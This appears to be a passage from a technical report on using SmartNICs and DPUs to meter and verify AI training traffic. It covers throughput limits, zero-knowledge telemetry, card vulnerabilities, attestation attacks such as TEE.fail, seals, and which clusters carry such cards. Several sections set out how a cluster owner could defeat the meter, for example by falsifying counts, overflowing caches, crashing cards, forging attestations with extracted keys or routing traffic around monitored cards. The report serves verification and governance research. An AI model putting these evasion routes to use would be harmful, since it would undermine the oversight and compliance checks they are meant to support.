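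North-south totals are commercially sensitive too. If a streamed token takes about 250 bytes, 12.5 terabytes of answers a day is roughly 50 billion tokens. At $2 per million tokens, that would be $100,000 in daily revenue. An operator could reveal less by reporting weekly totals, but the verifier would lose detail that helps identify training.

The operator could keep the totals secret by using a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a software prototype for internet providers. Each router regularly publishes a digest of its traffic log. The provider combines the logs and proves that a reported figure, such as the share of lost packets, follows from logs that match the digests. The operator of an AI cluster could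 use the same method to prove, for instance, that no card had sent more than a gigabyte outside the declared cluster in a given week.

Generating the proofs is the bottleneck. An and colleagues say the prototype isn't ready for large-scale use. But the proofs are small, and the operator can generate them later on separate machines to avoid slowing the network.

*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*, by Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, uses zero-knowledge proofs to control which traffic may pass. A user proves to a device on the network that encrypted traffic follows the network's policy, and the device learns nothing else about the contents. The system works with TLS 1.3, a standard for encrypting internet connections. Adapting it to gradients would be difficult because someone would first have to define forbidden training precisely enough to prove that a packet wasn't part of it.

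An and colleagues assume that the routers record traffic faithfully and that any tampering happens afterwards. An owner who controlled the software on its cards could make them log false counts from the start, publish digests of the false logs, and generate valid proofs about them.

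## Measured performance at 400 and 800 gigabits per second

Metering, gating and logging are practical only if the card can do them without slowing the training job. At 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), independent tests suggest that existing cards can count traffic and apply simple limits, but that their general-purpose cores can't hash all the traffic. At 800 Gb/s, most of the evidence comes from companies that make or buy the cards.

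### The time available for each packet

Training traffic can travel in packets carrying 4,096 bytes of data each. A 400 Gb/s link full of these packets carries about 12 million a second, or one every 82 nanoseconds. An 800 Gb/s link carries about 24 million a second, or one every 41 nanoseconds. With 64-byte packets, a 400 Gb/s link carries about 595 million a second.

Counting a packet takes about the same work whatever its size, so large packets cut the work of counting a given amount of data by a factor of nearly 50. They help much less with hashing, because the card still has to process every byte.

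The 16 Arm cores on a BlueField-3 run at about 2.1 gigahertz, which gives them a combined total of roughly 2,800 clock cycles for each 4,096-byte packet at 400 Gb/s. That is plenty for looking up an address and updating a total, but it is less than one cycle per byte, and software usually needs several cycles per byte to compute a secure hash.

The four jobs a verifier might want, from easiest to hardest, use different parts of the card:

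| Job | Path of the data | First bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reading hardware counters | Stays in the card's fixed circuits; software collects only the totals | Number of separate counters |
| Matching and rate-limiting flows | Passes through the embedded switch, which looks up a rule for each packet | Packet rate, then space in the flow tables |
| Encrypting or hashing every byte | Passes through a dedicated engine, or goes to memory and back if the engine is off the direct path | Speed of the engine, or memory bandwidth |
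| Inspecting contents on the cores | Goes to memory, where the cores read it before sending it on | Cores and memory bandwidth; also PCI Express if the data makes an extra trip to the host |

### Counting and limiting in fixed hardware

*XenoFlow* (Schrötter, Heimbrodt and Schnor, 2025) reports the most useful independent test of the embedded switch. In the test, two rules on a BlueField-3 sent each packet to one of two servers depending on whether its source address was odd or even. Each rule also counted the packets and bytes that matched it, so the card was doing basic metering.

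The card that Schrötter and colleagues tested handled up to 96.7 million small packets a second and dropped the rest. A full 400 Gb/s link carries about an eighth as many 4,096-byte packets a second, and a full 800 Gb/s link about a quarter as many. However, the card had 100 Gb/s ports, and it came close to that speed only when packets carried more than 1,024 bytes. Schrötter and colleagues believe the 400 Gb/s version has the same packet-processing circuits, but they didn't test one. They tested with requests to an internet address service, not RDMA traffic.

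A real meter would need far more than two rules. *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the BlueField-3's limit at up to 8 million rules, enough for a separate count for every other card in a 65,536-card cluster. But the meter would share the rule tables with forwarding and tenant isolation. The number of rules it needs also depends on which address it matches. OpenAI's cards typically spread each connection over 128 to 256 paths and write the path into the packet's outer address, so a meter that matched on that address could need hundreds of rules per connection. Matching on the inner address, which identifies the receiving card, would avoid this.

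Chang and colleagues also modelled a system that meters traffic to each destination. With 64-byte packets, the metering stage would use 267 Gb/s of the embedded switch's 400 Gb/s capacity. With 4,096-byte packets, it would use less than 6 Gb/s. They haven't yet checked the model's predictions on a real card.

Updating the rules is slow compared with forwarding packets. Schrötter and colleagues cite a test on the older BlueField-2 in which installing one rule took up to 305 microseconds. At that speed, a list of 8,000 permitted cards would load in about 2.4 seconds, which is fast enough for a list that changes a few times a week.

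In one test, a BlueField-3 added about 5.2 microseconds to each request's round trip, compared with 9.3 for similar software on a host. The delay came from sending the request through an extra card. A meter on a card that already carries the traffic should add less.

### Evidence at 800 gigabits

Araujo and colleagues, who work for OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, measured about 770 Gb/s between two GPUs with ConnectX-8 cards, using 32-kilobyte messages. Very short messages took 5.1 microseconds between cards on the same leaf switch and 6.5 microseconds between cards on different leaf switches. In a test with 42,000 GPUs, each card reached up to 736 Gb/s.

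None of these tests included a meter for an outside verifier. But the cards chose a path for every packet and tracked which paths worked, so fixed hardware can do some bookkeeping at this speed.

There is little independent evidence of performance at these speeds. *A Scalable Two-Stage Back-End Architecture for 400GbE Data Acquisition Systems* (2026) describes a test bench that sends three streams of 100 Gb/s each, in 8-kilobyte frames, to one ConnectX-8. Software on the host checks each stream for lost or out-of-order packets. Even at full speed, the three streams would use less than half of the combined capacity of the card's two 400 Gb/s ports.

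Nvidia's datasheet for BlueField-4 lists a maximum of 800 Gb/s and 64 Arm cores. These are vendor specifications, given without packet sizes or test conditions. Araujo and colleagues tested AMD's Pollara more realistically, connecting 64 GPUs through one 400 Gb/s card each. They compared two ways of sending RDMA traffic, so the trial doesn't show how fast the card would run a metering program.

### Encrypting and hashing every byte

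BlueField-3 has dedicated hardware for AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method. *TurboRetry* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to defend web servers against floods of connection requests. The card encrypted a small token for each new visitor and checked it when the visitor returned. It handled 3 million packets a second without dropping any, and its throughput was 10 to 20 times that of software on the host.

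Even so, 3 million packets a second is only a quarter of what a 400 Gb/s link carries in 4,096-byte packets, and the card was encrypting short tokens rather than whole packets. Most processors and encryption engines used in this kind of design are off the direct path, so packets have to detour to reach them.

Inline encryption puts the engine on the path to the link, so packets don't have to detour to reach it. Kfoury and colleagues cite IPsec tests in which a BlueField was 10 times faster than software. An FPGA-based card was 19 times faster than software with 64-byte packets and 483 times faster with 1,500-byte packets. These ratios depend heavily on the software's speed, so they don't establish that either card could fill a 400 Gb/s link.

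Tests on RDMA traffic are more relevant. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) describes an FPGA card that encrypts passing RDMA data at 100 Gb/s, while a host CPU doing the same encryption reached about 29 Gb/s. A newer research card, *SCENIC* (2026), has versions for 100 and 200 Gb/s links. Nvidia lists AES-GCM hardware on BlueField-4 for IPsec, TLS and PSP, but gives no separate speed for encryption.

An encryption engine can't replace a hashing engine. AES-GCM attaches a short authentication code to each packet, but anyone with the key can construct two different packets with the same code. An owner with the key could therefore log one packet and later produce the other. Amodo Design found that a BlueField-3 can't hash fast enough for a 400 Gb/s link, so the hashing would need other hardware.

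Cankaya estimates that reading packet headers and computing SHA-3, a standard secure hash, at 400 Gb/s would take less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA costing about $4,000. The calculation is as follows:

1. One SHA-3 circuit handles about 34 Gb/s and takes up about 5,500 of the FPGA's logic cells.
2. Twelve copies handle about 410 Gb/s and take up 66,000 cells.
3. The FPGA has 522,720 cells, so the hashing uses about 13% of them.
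4. Reading the headers uses another 5% to 10%.

By the same arithmetic, 800 Gb/s in one direction would take 36% to 45% of the chip, and covering both directions would nearly fill it.

The estimate is plausible because engineers have demonstrated the parts separately. One group built an FPGA circuit that reads headers at more than a terabit per second. But the hashing figure comes from an older chip, and a complete device would also need space for buffers, timestamps and signatures. A nearly full FPGA is often hard to run at top speed, so the margin is much more comfortable at 400 Gb/s than at 800.

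### When packets go to the cores

Moving packets through a card's cores takes a lot of processing time even without inspection. In a 100 Gb/s test of BlueField-2 described in *Performance Characteristics of the BlueField-2 SmartNIC* (2021), packet handling left five cores less than 1% of their time for other work. *Characterizing Off-path SmartNIC for Accelerating Distributed Systems* (2022) compares the same card with a ConnectX-6, an ordinary network card. RDMA traffic to the host had lower throughput and higher delay on the BlueField-2, so the extra hardware slowed even traffic that didn't need it.

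BlueField-3 performs considerably better. It has Arm cores and a data-path accelerator (DPA), a group of 16 small cores beside the network hardware that can run 256 tasks at once. *Demystifying Datapath Accelerator Enhanced Off-path SmartNIC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on two servers connected directly through BlueField-3 cards with two 200 Gb/s ports each. The Arm cores, the DPA and the host's CPU could each keep up with 400 Gb/s when packets were 1 kilobyte, but none of them could with 64-byte packets.

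These tests used light tasks, such as swapping a packet's source and destination addresses. When Chen and colleagues made the program read more of each packet, the DPA slowed sharply, while the Arm cores slowed only slightly. Reaching the Arm cores adds about 500 nanoseconds, because packets must cross the card's internal switch.

Memory bandwidth is likely the next limit. Chang and colleagues measured 610 Gb/s for the Arm cores. Writing a 400 Gb/s stream to memory and reading it back once would take 800 Gb/s, so the cores can keep up only if they finish processing many of the packets while those packets are still in the cache.

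A card could avoid these limits by hashing only a sample of packets. If a secure hash takes 10 cycles per byte in software, all 16 Arm cores together could hash about 27 Gb/s, or 7% of a 400 Gb/s link. A verifier would need far less than that to compare a few thousand random packets with a log.

### How much delay a training job can tolerate

In ordinary training, every copy of the model waits for the slowest exchange to finish before starting the next step. In the Llama example, each card takes 0.25 seconds to send its share of the gradients at 400 Gb/s. If a badly configured meter halved the speed of a single card, that exchange would take 0.5 seconds. Unless the GPUs could do other work in the meantime, all 16,384 would wait, and each 6.2-second step would take 4% longer, which is about as much lost work as removing 600 GPUs.

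Araujo and colleagues observed a training run on 50,000 GPUs in which a faulty optical component repeatedly cut part of the connection to three of the job's servers. Over the next minute, throughput for the whole job fell by about 25%, then recovered.

Small, steady delays do much less harm. In Bonato and colleagues' model of training xAI's Grok-1 on 4,096 GPUs, raising the delay between servers from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond lengthened a training step from about 11 seconds to 31. On 16 GPUs, the same change added less than 0.3% to the step time, because fewer messages had to wait for one another. Within the 1 to 50 microseconds typical of data-centre networks, changes in delay had a negligible effect.

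Their model also gives a rough upper limit on the delay a meter would add. In the worst part of the range, about 22,500 messages per step must be sent one after another, so each extra microsecond per message adds 22.5 milliseconds, or 0.2% of an 11-second step. The 500-nanosecond trip to the Arm cores would add at most 0.1%, and the full 5.2 microseconds from Schrötter and colleagues' test about 1%. Faster GPUs or larger clusters could make a job more sensitive to this delay.

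Retimers, which clean up and resend the signal on a copper cable, each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay, according to Cankaya. The delay is probably longer at the newest link speeds. On the network between servers, one retimer would lengthen the Grok step by about 0.01%. But a verifier would mainly want retimers for tapping copper links inside a scale-up domain, where the total delay is only a few hundred nanoseconds and the GPUs exchange data much more often.

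Irregular delays are harder to assess. Bonato and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of messages took 250 microseconds instead of 5, the Grok job would slow down by only 0.1%. This figure averages the fast and slow cases, so it probably understates the harm when every step includes a few late messages and the whole job has to wait for them. A meter that delays every packet by the same small amount is therefore safer than one that is usually faster but occasionally stalls.

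Lost packets matter less if the card can resend them by another route. When Araujo and colleagues made one of 16 paths drop 20% of its packets, the cards stopped using that path and kept their full speed. A gate that drops packets at one switch might therefore just move the traffic to other paths.

Rate limits can slow training much more. In Bonato and colleagues' model, cutting each link from 200 to 100 Gb/s roughly doubles the length of a training step for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 GPUs, but barely affects Grok. They also report that cutting the links to 20 Gb/s makes a Llama step nearly 30 times longer. That figure is hard to believe, because even a job that only communicated should take just 10 times as long with a tenth of the bandwidth.

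### Which jobs are feasible now

| Job | At 400 Gb/s | At 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Reading counters | Yes | Very likely |
| Matching and rate-limiting flows | Yes for large packets, though tests with thousands of rules and RDMA traffic would help | Probably; needs an independent test |
| Encrypting every byte | Probably, with an inline engine | Nvidia sells the hardware; its speed needs an independent test |
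| Hashing every byte | Not on a BlueField-3's cores; plausible on an added FPGA | Plausible on a large FPGA, but with less room to spare |
| Inspecting contents on the cores | Simple header checks on every packet, or closer inspection of a small sample | Small samples at most |

At 800 Gb/s, the cores may not get the data at all, because gradients bypass the DPU in Nvidia's Astra design.

### When the user wants the meter to fail

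Benchmarks are normally run by people who want the card to work well, whereas an owner trying to hide traffic would look for conditions in which it works badly. For example, the DPA slows down by up to 25 times when its working data outgrows a 1.5-megabyte cache. In Chang and colleagues' model, a program that tracks the sources of suspicious traffic uses 168 bytes of stored data per packet. Running it on every 4,096-byte packet at 400 Gb/s would take 16 Gb/s of memory bandwidth. The DPA has 200 Gb/s when the data fits in the cache but only 8 Gb/s when it doesn't. An owner who opened enough extra connections to overflow the cache could limit the program to checking about half of the packets.

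The designer decides what happens to the other half. Schrötter and colleagues' card dropped packets it couldn't handle, which would suit a verifier because no traffic got through uncounted. Wu and colleagues instead let the host take over if their card fails, so that the website stays online. That is sensible for a website, but an owner could evade a meter built the same way by crashing the card.

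An owner could also make a working meter look too slow to use. When Schrötter and colleagues first set up their card, it reached only about 1 Gb/s because a missing setting sent every packet through an Arm core. They found and fixed the problem, but an owner who wanted to get rid of the meter could leave the setting wrong and show the verifier the slow result. The verifier should therefore have its own engineers configure the card and repeat the test.

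## Attacks on the cards and what physical possession changes

A card that performs well in benchmarks can still fail under deliberate attack. *SADRA* (2026), a design for servers that share memory over a network, uses SmartNICs to check every remote request. It calls the checks tamper-resistant "under the untrusted-host model", meaning that hostile software on the server can't alter them. But an AI company that owns its cards also has the management passwords, and it can take a card out and put it on a workbench.

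### A tenant with software on the host

Cloud companies often divide a network card into *virtual functions*, each of which looks like a separate card to one virtual machine. On 1 July 2026, Nvidia disclosed two very similar flaws in the way BlueField and ConnectX cards handle commands. Either flaw could let a user with a virtual function make the card write outside the memory meant for the command, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) and *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The user might then be able to run their own code on the card.

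Nvidia disclosed another flaw later that month, in the software that makes a BlueField-3 look like a standard virtual network device. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* (2026) reports that a virtual machine user with few privileges could exploit it by sending a malicious message. Nvidia found the flaw itself, and nobody had reported an attack that used it.

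A tenant who could run code on the card might be able to change a meter's counts. The card's signed report might not show this, because the measurements in it probably date from the last restart. A restart would normally remove the tenant's code, but the tenant could repeat the attack until the operator installed a patch.

Locking the host out of a BlueField card depends on the card's firmware, and two older flaws affected that barrier. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-25519* (2023) describes how a "restricted host", which is supposed to have limited power over the card, could gain extra privileges. *CVE-2024-0106*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in the same firmware that could let an attacker tamper with data.

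Some attackers may not need access to the host. *Security Aspects of Using Smart NICs* (2020) cites two presentations on taking over a smart network card with a specially crafted packet.

A cloud operator that rents a cluster to an AI company has reason to fix such flaws quickly, because they also endanger its other customers. A company that trains models on its own cluster has less reason to hurry.

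### Another tenant on the same card

Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues (2024), in *SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC*, tested whether programs on the same card could attack one another. On a Marvell LiquidIO card running in a mode that gives every program full access to memory, one program corrupted another's packets and stole the rules that another program used to recognise threats. On a Netronome Agilio card, a program overloaded the internal connection between components and crashed the card, which then needed a power cycle.

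Zhou and colleagues had no BlueField to attack. Based on its design, they believed it had the best isolation of any commercial SmartNIC, because its Arm cores can keep some code in a protected area of memory. But the operating system that manages that area can still read and change the programs in it, so a verifier who put a meter there would need to know who signs that operating system.

In a training cluster, the software most likely to share a card with the meter is the owner's. Khalilov, Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zürich found that existing cards that process packets on the direct path can't guarantee each user a share of the processing time or bandwidth. The owner's software might therefore be able to deprive the meter of the processing time or bandwidth it needs without breaking into it.

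Zhou and colleagues propose S-NIC, hardware that would protect a program even from the card's own operating system. When a program starts, S-NIC computes a hash of its code and of the rules that decide which packets it receives. The card can sign this hash, so an outside verifier could check that the meter was the agreed one and that the rules sent it the right traffic. The card's owner could still use the operating system to shut the meter down, but could not secretly alter it.

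In simulations, S-NIC reduced throughput by less than 1.7%, while chip area rose by up to 8.89% and power use by up to 11.45%. These overheads seem fairly modest, but a manufacturer would have to design a new chip. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the hardware has no bugs and that a data-centre operator can't tap the card's memory. Giantsidi and colleagues likewise assume that nobody has tampered with the physical package of their research card, so neither design tries to defend against an owner who physically attacks the card.

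### Weaknesses in RDMA and InfiniBand

Attacks that exploit weak RDMA keys could mislead a verifier, because a machine that forged packets on another machine's connection would make its traffic look like the other machine's. If a meter counted bytes at the sender's own port, the total would still be correct, but the breakdown by connection could be wrong.

Nvidia's security guidelines for InfiniBand mostly recommend protective settings, which can keep out a tenant but not an owner.

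Switches also need security patches. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists software for Nvidia's InfiniBand switches among the affected products. It also describes two high-severity flaws in Cumulus Linux, Nvidia's operating system for Ethernet switches. A verifier who compares a card's count with a switch's therefore gets better protection if the two devices run different software.

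### An administrator with the password

Published severity scores, which run from 0 to 10, can mislead a verifier because they are based on the assumption that the administrator is honest. A flaw usually scores lower if the attacker needs high privileges to exploit it.

| Flaw | Access needed | Severity | Published | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual network device (CVE-2026-65094) | Ordinary user of a virtual machine | 9.0 | July 2026 | Nvidia supplied patches on 28 July |
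| Command interface (CVE-2025-23350) | User with a virtual function | 9.0 | 1 July 2026 | Fixed in newer firmware for all four listed version lines |
| Host isolation (CVE-2023-25519) | Software on a restricted host | 7.8 | September 2023 | Fixed in newer firmware for at least some cards |
| Management interface (CVE-2025-23299) | High privileges on the system | 6.7 | October 2025 | Dell's fix for its servers followed in 2026 |

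The flaw that should worry a verifier most has the lowest score. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) says that a malicious user with high privileges could run any code through the management interface. An administrator can already turn off zero-trust mode with a password, but normally can't replace the network chip's firmware without Nvidia's signature. A flaw like this might provide a way around the signature requirement. In 2024, TZCERT, Tanzania's computer emergency team, also passed on a warning that an attacker might be able to take over the remote-administration computers on BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 cards.

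The notices only partly show how long repairs take. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates Nvidia's patches for the virtual-device flaw to the month the flaw was disclosed. Nvidia reserved the number for the command-interface flaw's entry in January 2025, but companies often reserve numbers in advance, so the repair didn't necessarily take 18 months.

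Customers who get updates from their server manufacturer may wait longer. INCIBE published the management flaw on 22 October 2025, and Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026), which fixes it in PowerEdge servers, came at least ten weeks later. During that time, an owner running vulnerable firmware could have said it was waiting for Dell, whether or not that was the real reason.

### An owner with the hardware on a bench

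The best evidence on physical attacks comes from server processors. Many have a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. A TEE can also sign a report of which program it is running.

In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack on the TEEs in recent Intel and AMD processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they placed a small device between a memory module and the motherboard and observed the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption can turn the same data into the same ciphertext every time, so the researchers could infer secrets from repeated patterns. Their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas an earlier study had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

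Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel processor and could use it to sign false reports that an unprotected program was running in a TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Chuang and colleagues also presented the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in another computer as their own. This last result is particularly relevant to cluster membership because the signature was genuine but didn't show which machine contained the GPU.

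*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) notes that the attacker also has to control the operating system. This is a serious obstacle for a visitor to a data centre, but the owner already has that control. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security, and about 15 according to the forum post.

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an earlier attack on older server memory by researchers from the same two universities, Georgia Tech and Purdue. According to Intel, WireTap passively reads encrypted memory. Battering RAM, a separate attack on the same kind of memory by researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects memory accesses, so it can change protected data as well as read it. Intel says that WireTap and Battering RAM can both extract attestation keys.

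Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both say that their products aren't designed to defend against such physical attacks. AMD doesn't plan a fix, and Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors. Excluding these attacks is reasonable for most cloud customers, who rely on the cloud company to guard the building, but it doesn't help a verifier who is checking that company.

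None of these three studies tested a DPU, so the result may not apply to one. The TEE.fail device fits into a memory slot, so an attacker would need another way to connect if the card's memory were soldered on. The attack also works only if secrets pass through external memory. On a BlueField-3, a security controller signs the report, and this attack wouldn't expose a key that never left the controller. An owner with months to work could try other methods, though, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that secure boot is not completely resistant to physical attacks. A verifier should ask for bench tests of the exact card model before assuming the card is safe or unsafe.

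The value of a stolen key also depends on what the verifier accepts. Chuang and colleagues' forgeries worked because the verifier accepted a key from any genuine, updated processor. Some users now accept only particular processors that they know are in secure buildings. An enrolment list that ties each card's certificate to one switch port would similarly force the owner to steal a separate key for each card it wanted to impersonate. At 15 minutes each, stealing keys from 80 cards, or 1% of an 8,000-card cluster, would take 20 hours, which is not enough to stop a determined owner.

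An owner could also leave the monitored cards intact and send hidden traffic through a second card or a direct cable between servers. The monitored cards would still run genuine firmware and report accurate counts of the traffic they carried. *Technical Options* notes that an attacker may find it easier to disconnect an add-on device from an AI chip than one built into the chip. Sealing only the network card therefore protects its counts from tampering but does not ensure that all traffic goes through it.

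### Seals and inspections

A seal works best against an owner who wants to avoid getting caught. *Technical Options* concludes that tamper-evident enclosures are enough for verification, as long as nobody can secretly tamper with a large number of devices. An owner who doesn't mind getting caught could break the seals and keep training. Gating would therefore need an enclosure that permanently disables the AI chip before anyone can get past the controls.

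A false alarm in such an enclosure could destroy an expensive chip. *Technical Options* calls for false alarms to be rare and for the enclosure to work with both air and liquid cooling. Its rough guide is that an added cost of 1–2% is acceptable in typical cases, or 5% if regulations require it. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the technologies that still need to be designed and manufactured.

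Ordinary repairs would also break seals. In the 8,000-card cluster, about three cards fail each week, so technicians would have to open about that many servers. An inspector would have to watch each repair or check the server afterwards, then apply a new seal.

Inspections can detect tampering only if it leaves a mark. If the owner left visibly broken seals on 80 of the 8,000 cards, an inspector who checked 300 at random would very probably find at least one. But if the owner could extract a key and reassemble the card without a trace, even checking all 8,000 would not reveal the tampering.

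Cameras could catch someone opening a server, even briefly, but the verifier would have to control the footage. Footage also wouldn't show what an administrator did remotely. Nor would cameras help if the owner had extracted the keys before installing the cards, because those keys would still work. To prevent this, the vendor could ship the cards directly to the inspectors, who would keep them sealed until installation.

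### Cross-checks and cards that go silent

Independent measurements can expose a false report even if nobody notices the tampering. An owner with a stolen key can sign any byte count, but it has to match the switch's count and any packets the verifier captures with a splitter. The splitter is the stronger check if the verifier controls its output, because the owner may be able to alter both the card's count and the switch's.

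Baker and colleagues expect that owners can probably get around technical checks, such as network taps and power sensors, until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could offer some assurance sooner.

An owner might decide that sending no report is safer than sending a false one. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation. An AI agreement could also make refusal itself a violation.

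Cards also go silent when they break, so a fine for every silent card would punish an honest owner about three times a week. A grace period would avoid this, but it would let a dishonest owner send data while the card is silent. At 400 gigabits per second, one card can send about 4.3 petabytes in a day, enough for two million of Covenant-72B's compressed updates.

If a card stopped reporting, the switch could block its traffic until it reported again. This would give the owner a strong reason to replace broken cards quickly, but a fault in the verifier's own reporting system could stop the whole training job. A milder rule would let the traffic continue and count everything the switch carried for that card as traffic to undeclared machines. If such traffic were capped, an owner who let cards stop reporting would use up its allowance.

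## Which AI clusters have these cards, and on which links

A card can meter or block traffic only on the links it sits on. Most public data show how many cards companies buy, but it would be much more useful for a verifier to know where the cards are installed. Crehan Research (2025), a market-research firm, found that Amazon and Microsoft accounted for most of the DPUs and SmartNICs installed on Ethernet networks in 2024. Alibaba, CoreWeave, Google, IBM, Oracle and xAI accounted for most of the rest. Shipments and revenue both grew by nearly 30% that year.

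Most of the cards in Crehan's count belong to companies that rent servers to customers. Most are also "self-built", meaning that the cloud company that owns them also makes them, as with Nitro, instead of buying them from a vendor such as Nvidia. Sales by independent vendors were growing much faster, though.

Amazon used to dominate the market even more. Converge Digest reported that Dell'Oro Group, another market-research firm, estimated Amazon's share at over 90% of SmartNIC ports shipped in the second quarter of 2019. It also reported that Amazon had 73% of SmartNIC revenue by the third quarter of 2020.

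### Why the totals differ

CITIC Securities, a Chinese broker, calls ConnectX cards "AI DPUs" and BlueField cards "full-function DPUs" in a note that appears in 中金在线's *中信证券：DPU承担组网与存储管理基础 AI时代量价齐升* (2026). By that definition, a server with eight GPUs, a ConnectX-7 card for each GPU and one BlueField-3 for north-south traffic has nine DPUs. Crehan would probably count one DPU and eight "foundational" cards, its term for plain network cards.

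The BlueField's share also depends on whether one counts cards or spending. CITIC puts the price of a ConnectX-7 at about $1,000 for large buyers and that of a BlueField-3 at nearly $4,000, so the BlueField is 11% of the cards in this server but a third of the spending on them. The whole market had a similar split in 2023, when SmartNICs brought in more than half of the revenue but plain cards made up most of the shipments, according to Crehan Research's *Annual Server-Class Ethernet NIC Revenue Reached $6 Billion in 2023* (2024).

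SuperNICs are hard to classify because a BlueField-3 SuperNIC has Arm cores, like a DPU, but ships with them turned off. Crehan may list xAI as a DPU buyer only because it counted xAI's SuperNICs as DPUs.

The most recent figures by type of card come from Crehan Research's *Server-Class Ethernet NIC Revenues Have Doubled in Just Two Years* (2026). Revenue from all server-class Ethernet cards rose from less than $6 billion in 2023 to over $13 billion in 2025. Sales of 200- and 400-gigabit cards more than tripled in 2025. Plain cards and DPUs both grew strongly. Crehan says that plain cards are the usual choice for connecting GPUs to one another, while DPUs and SmartNICs are common at the front end, which carries north-south traffic.

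Dell'Oro's older forecasts show how much the scope affects the total. Dell'Oro Group's *Accelerated Computing Will Demand Server Connectivity of 400 Gbps and Higher Speeds* predicted in January 2024 that the market, excluding the networks between AI servers, would exceed $8 billion by 2028. Crehan's total, which includes those networks, passed that figure at least three years early. Six months after that forecast, Dell'Oro Group's *Back-end Ethernet Server Connectivity for AI Will Become Dominant Market Driver* expected traffic between AI servers to increase demand for SmartNICs. This seems to contradict Crehan, but the two firms may put the same cards in different categories.

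Crehan's figures also leave out InfiniBand. Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026), so InfiniBand still had a substantial share. In an InfiniBand design from NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*, each GPU has a ConnectX-8 SuperNIC, which lacks a DPU's general-purpose cores.

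DPU sales could soon rise sharply for reasons unrelated to training. In January 2026, Dell'Oro Group (2026) expected only modest growth in front-end cards. Pipeline's *Dell'Oro Group Predicts $1.8 Trillion Data Center IT Market* reports that by July the firm expected growth to accelerate, partly because AI agents and inference need more ordinary servers. Many of those servers will have DPUs but won't exchange gradients.

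### The clusters, one by one

Amazon's clusters are the clearest case of SmartNICs on the gradient links, because their AI servers exchange data through Nitro cards. Amazon's Trainium3 UltraServer joins up to 144 chips in one scale-up domain, compared with eight GPUs in an ordinary GPU server.

Microsoft was the other big buyer of DPUs in 2024, but it seems to use different cards on the links between GPUs, which carry gradients. Araujo and colleagues ran their main tests of Microsoft's training network on ConnectX-8 cards.

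**Meta** trained Llama 3.1 on servers with eight GPUs each. Dell'Oro Group names Meta among the companies adopting Ethernet between AI servers, but that barely narrows down which network card Meta uses, since Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD all sell suitable ones. Meta isn't among the eight DPU buyers that Crehan named, so ordinary NICs probably carry most of its gradient traffic.

**Oracle.** Oracle says its Acceleron SmartNIC combines storage, management and tenant traffic on one physical interface. At startup, the card splits into a part the customer manages and a part Oracle manages. Tenant traffic could include gradients, but Oracle's description doesn't cover links between GPUs, and those links may use separate cards. Oracle also has Vera Rubin racks with 72 GPUs each.

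xAI's Colossus is the best-documented example outside Amazon. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024) describes a tour paid for by Supermicro, which built many of the servers. Each server had eight GPUs and nine 400-gigabit links. Each GPU had its own BlueField-3 SuperNIC on the RDMA network, and the CPUs used the ninth link, which led to separate switches.

xAI's Colossus cluster had about 100,000 GPUs and about 100,000 cards with Arm cores, on the links a verifier would want to monitor. But Kennedy doesn't mention the cards' mode, and the cores may well have been off. xAI has since expanded the cluster, and the newer servers may have different cards.

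**Google.** Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, connect directly to one another. An Ironwood pod joins more than 9,000 TPUs in one scale-up domain, so gradients use the ordinary data-centre network only when a job spans several pods. Google also rents out Nvidia GPUs. Crehan Research reported in 2023 that Google was installing Intel's IPUs in its A3 GPU machines, but didn't say which links the IPUs handled.

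**China.** By January 2022, ByteDance's inference and training systems for recommendations covered hundreds of clusters and tens of thousands of machines, according to *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale*. These systems don't train language models. RDMA cards carry their traffic over Ethernet, while software on the host schedules the transfers and issues the send commands to the card. This setup doesn't depend on DPUs, though ByteDance may also have them. Some Chinese scale-up domains are much larger than a server, such as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 AI chips.

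| Operator | Card between servers | DPU or SmartNIC on that path? | Accelerators per scale-up domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nitro card | Yes | 8 in an ordinary GPU server; up to 144 with Trainium3 |
| Microsoft | ConnectX-8 in tests of its network | Probably not a DPU | 72 in a Vera Rubin rack |
| Meta | Unclear | Probably not | 8 in the Llama 3.1 cluster |
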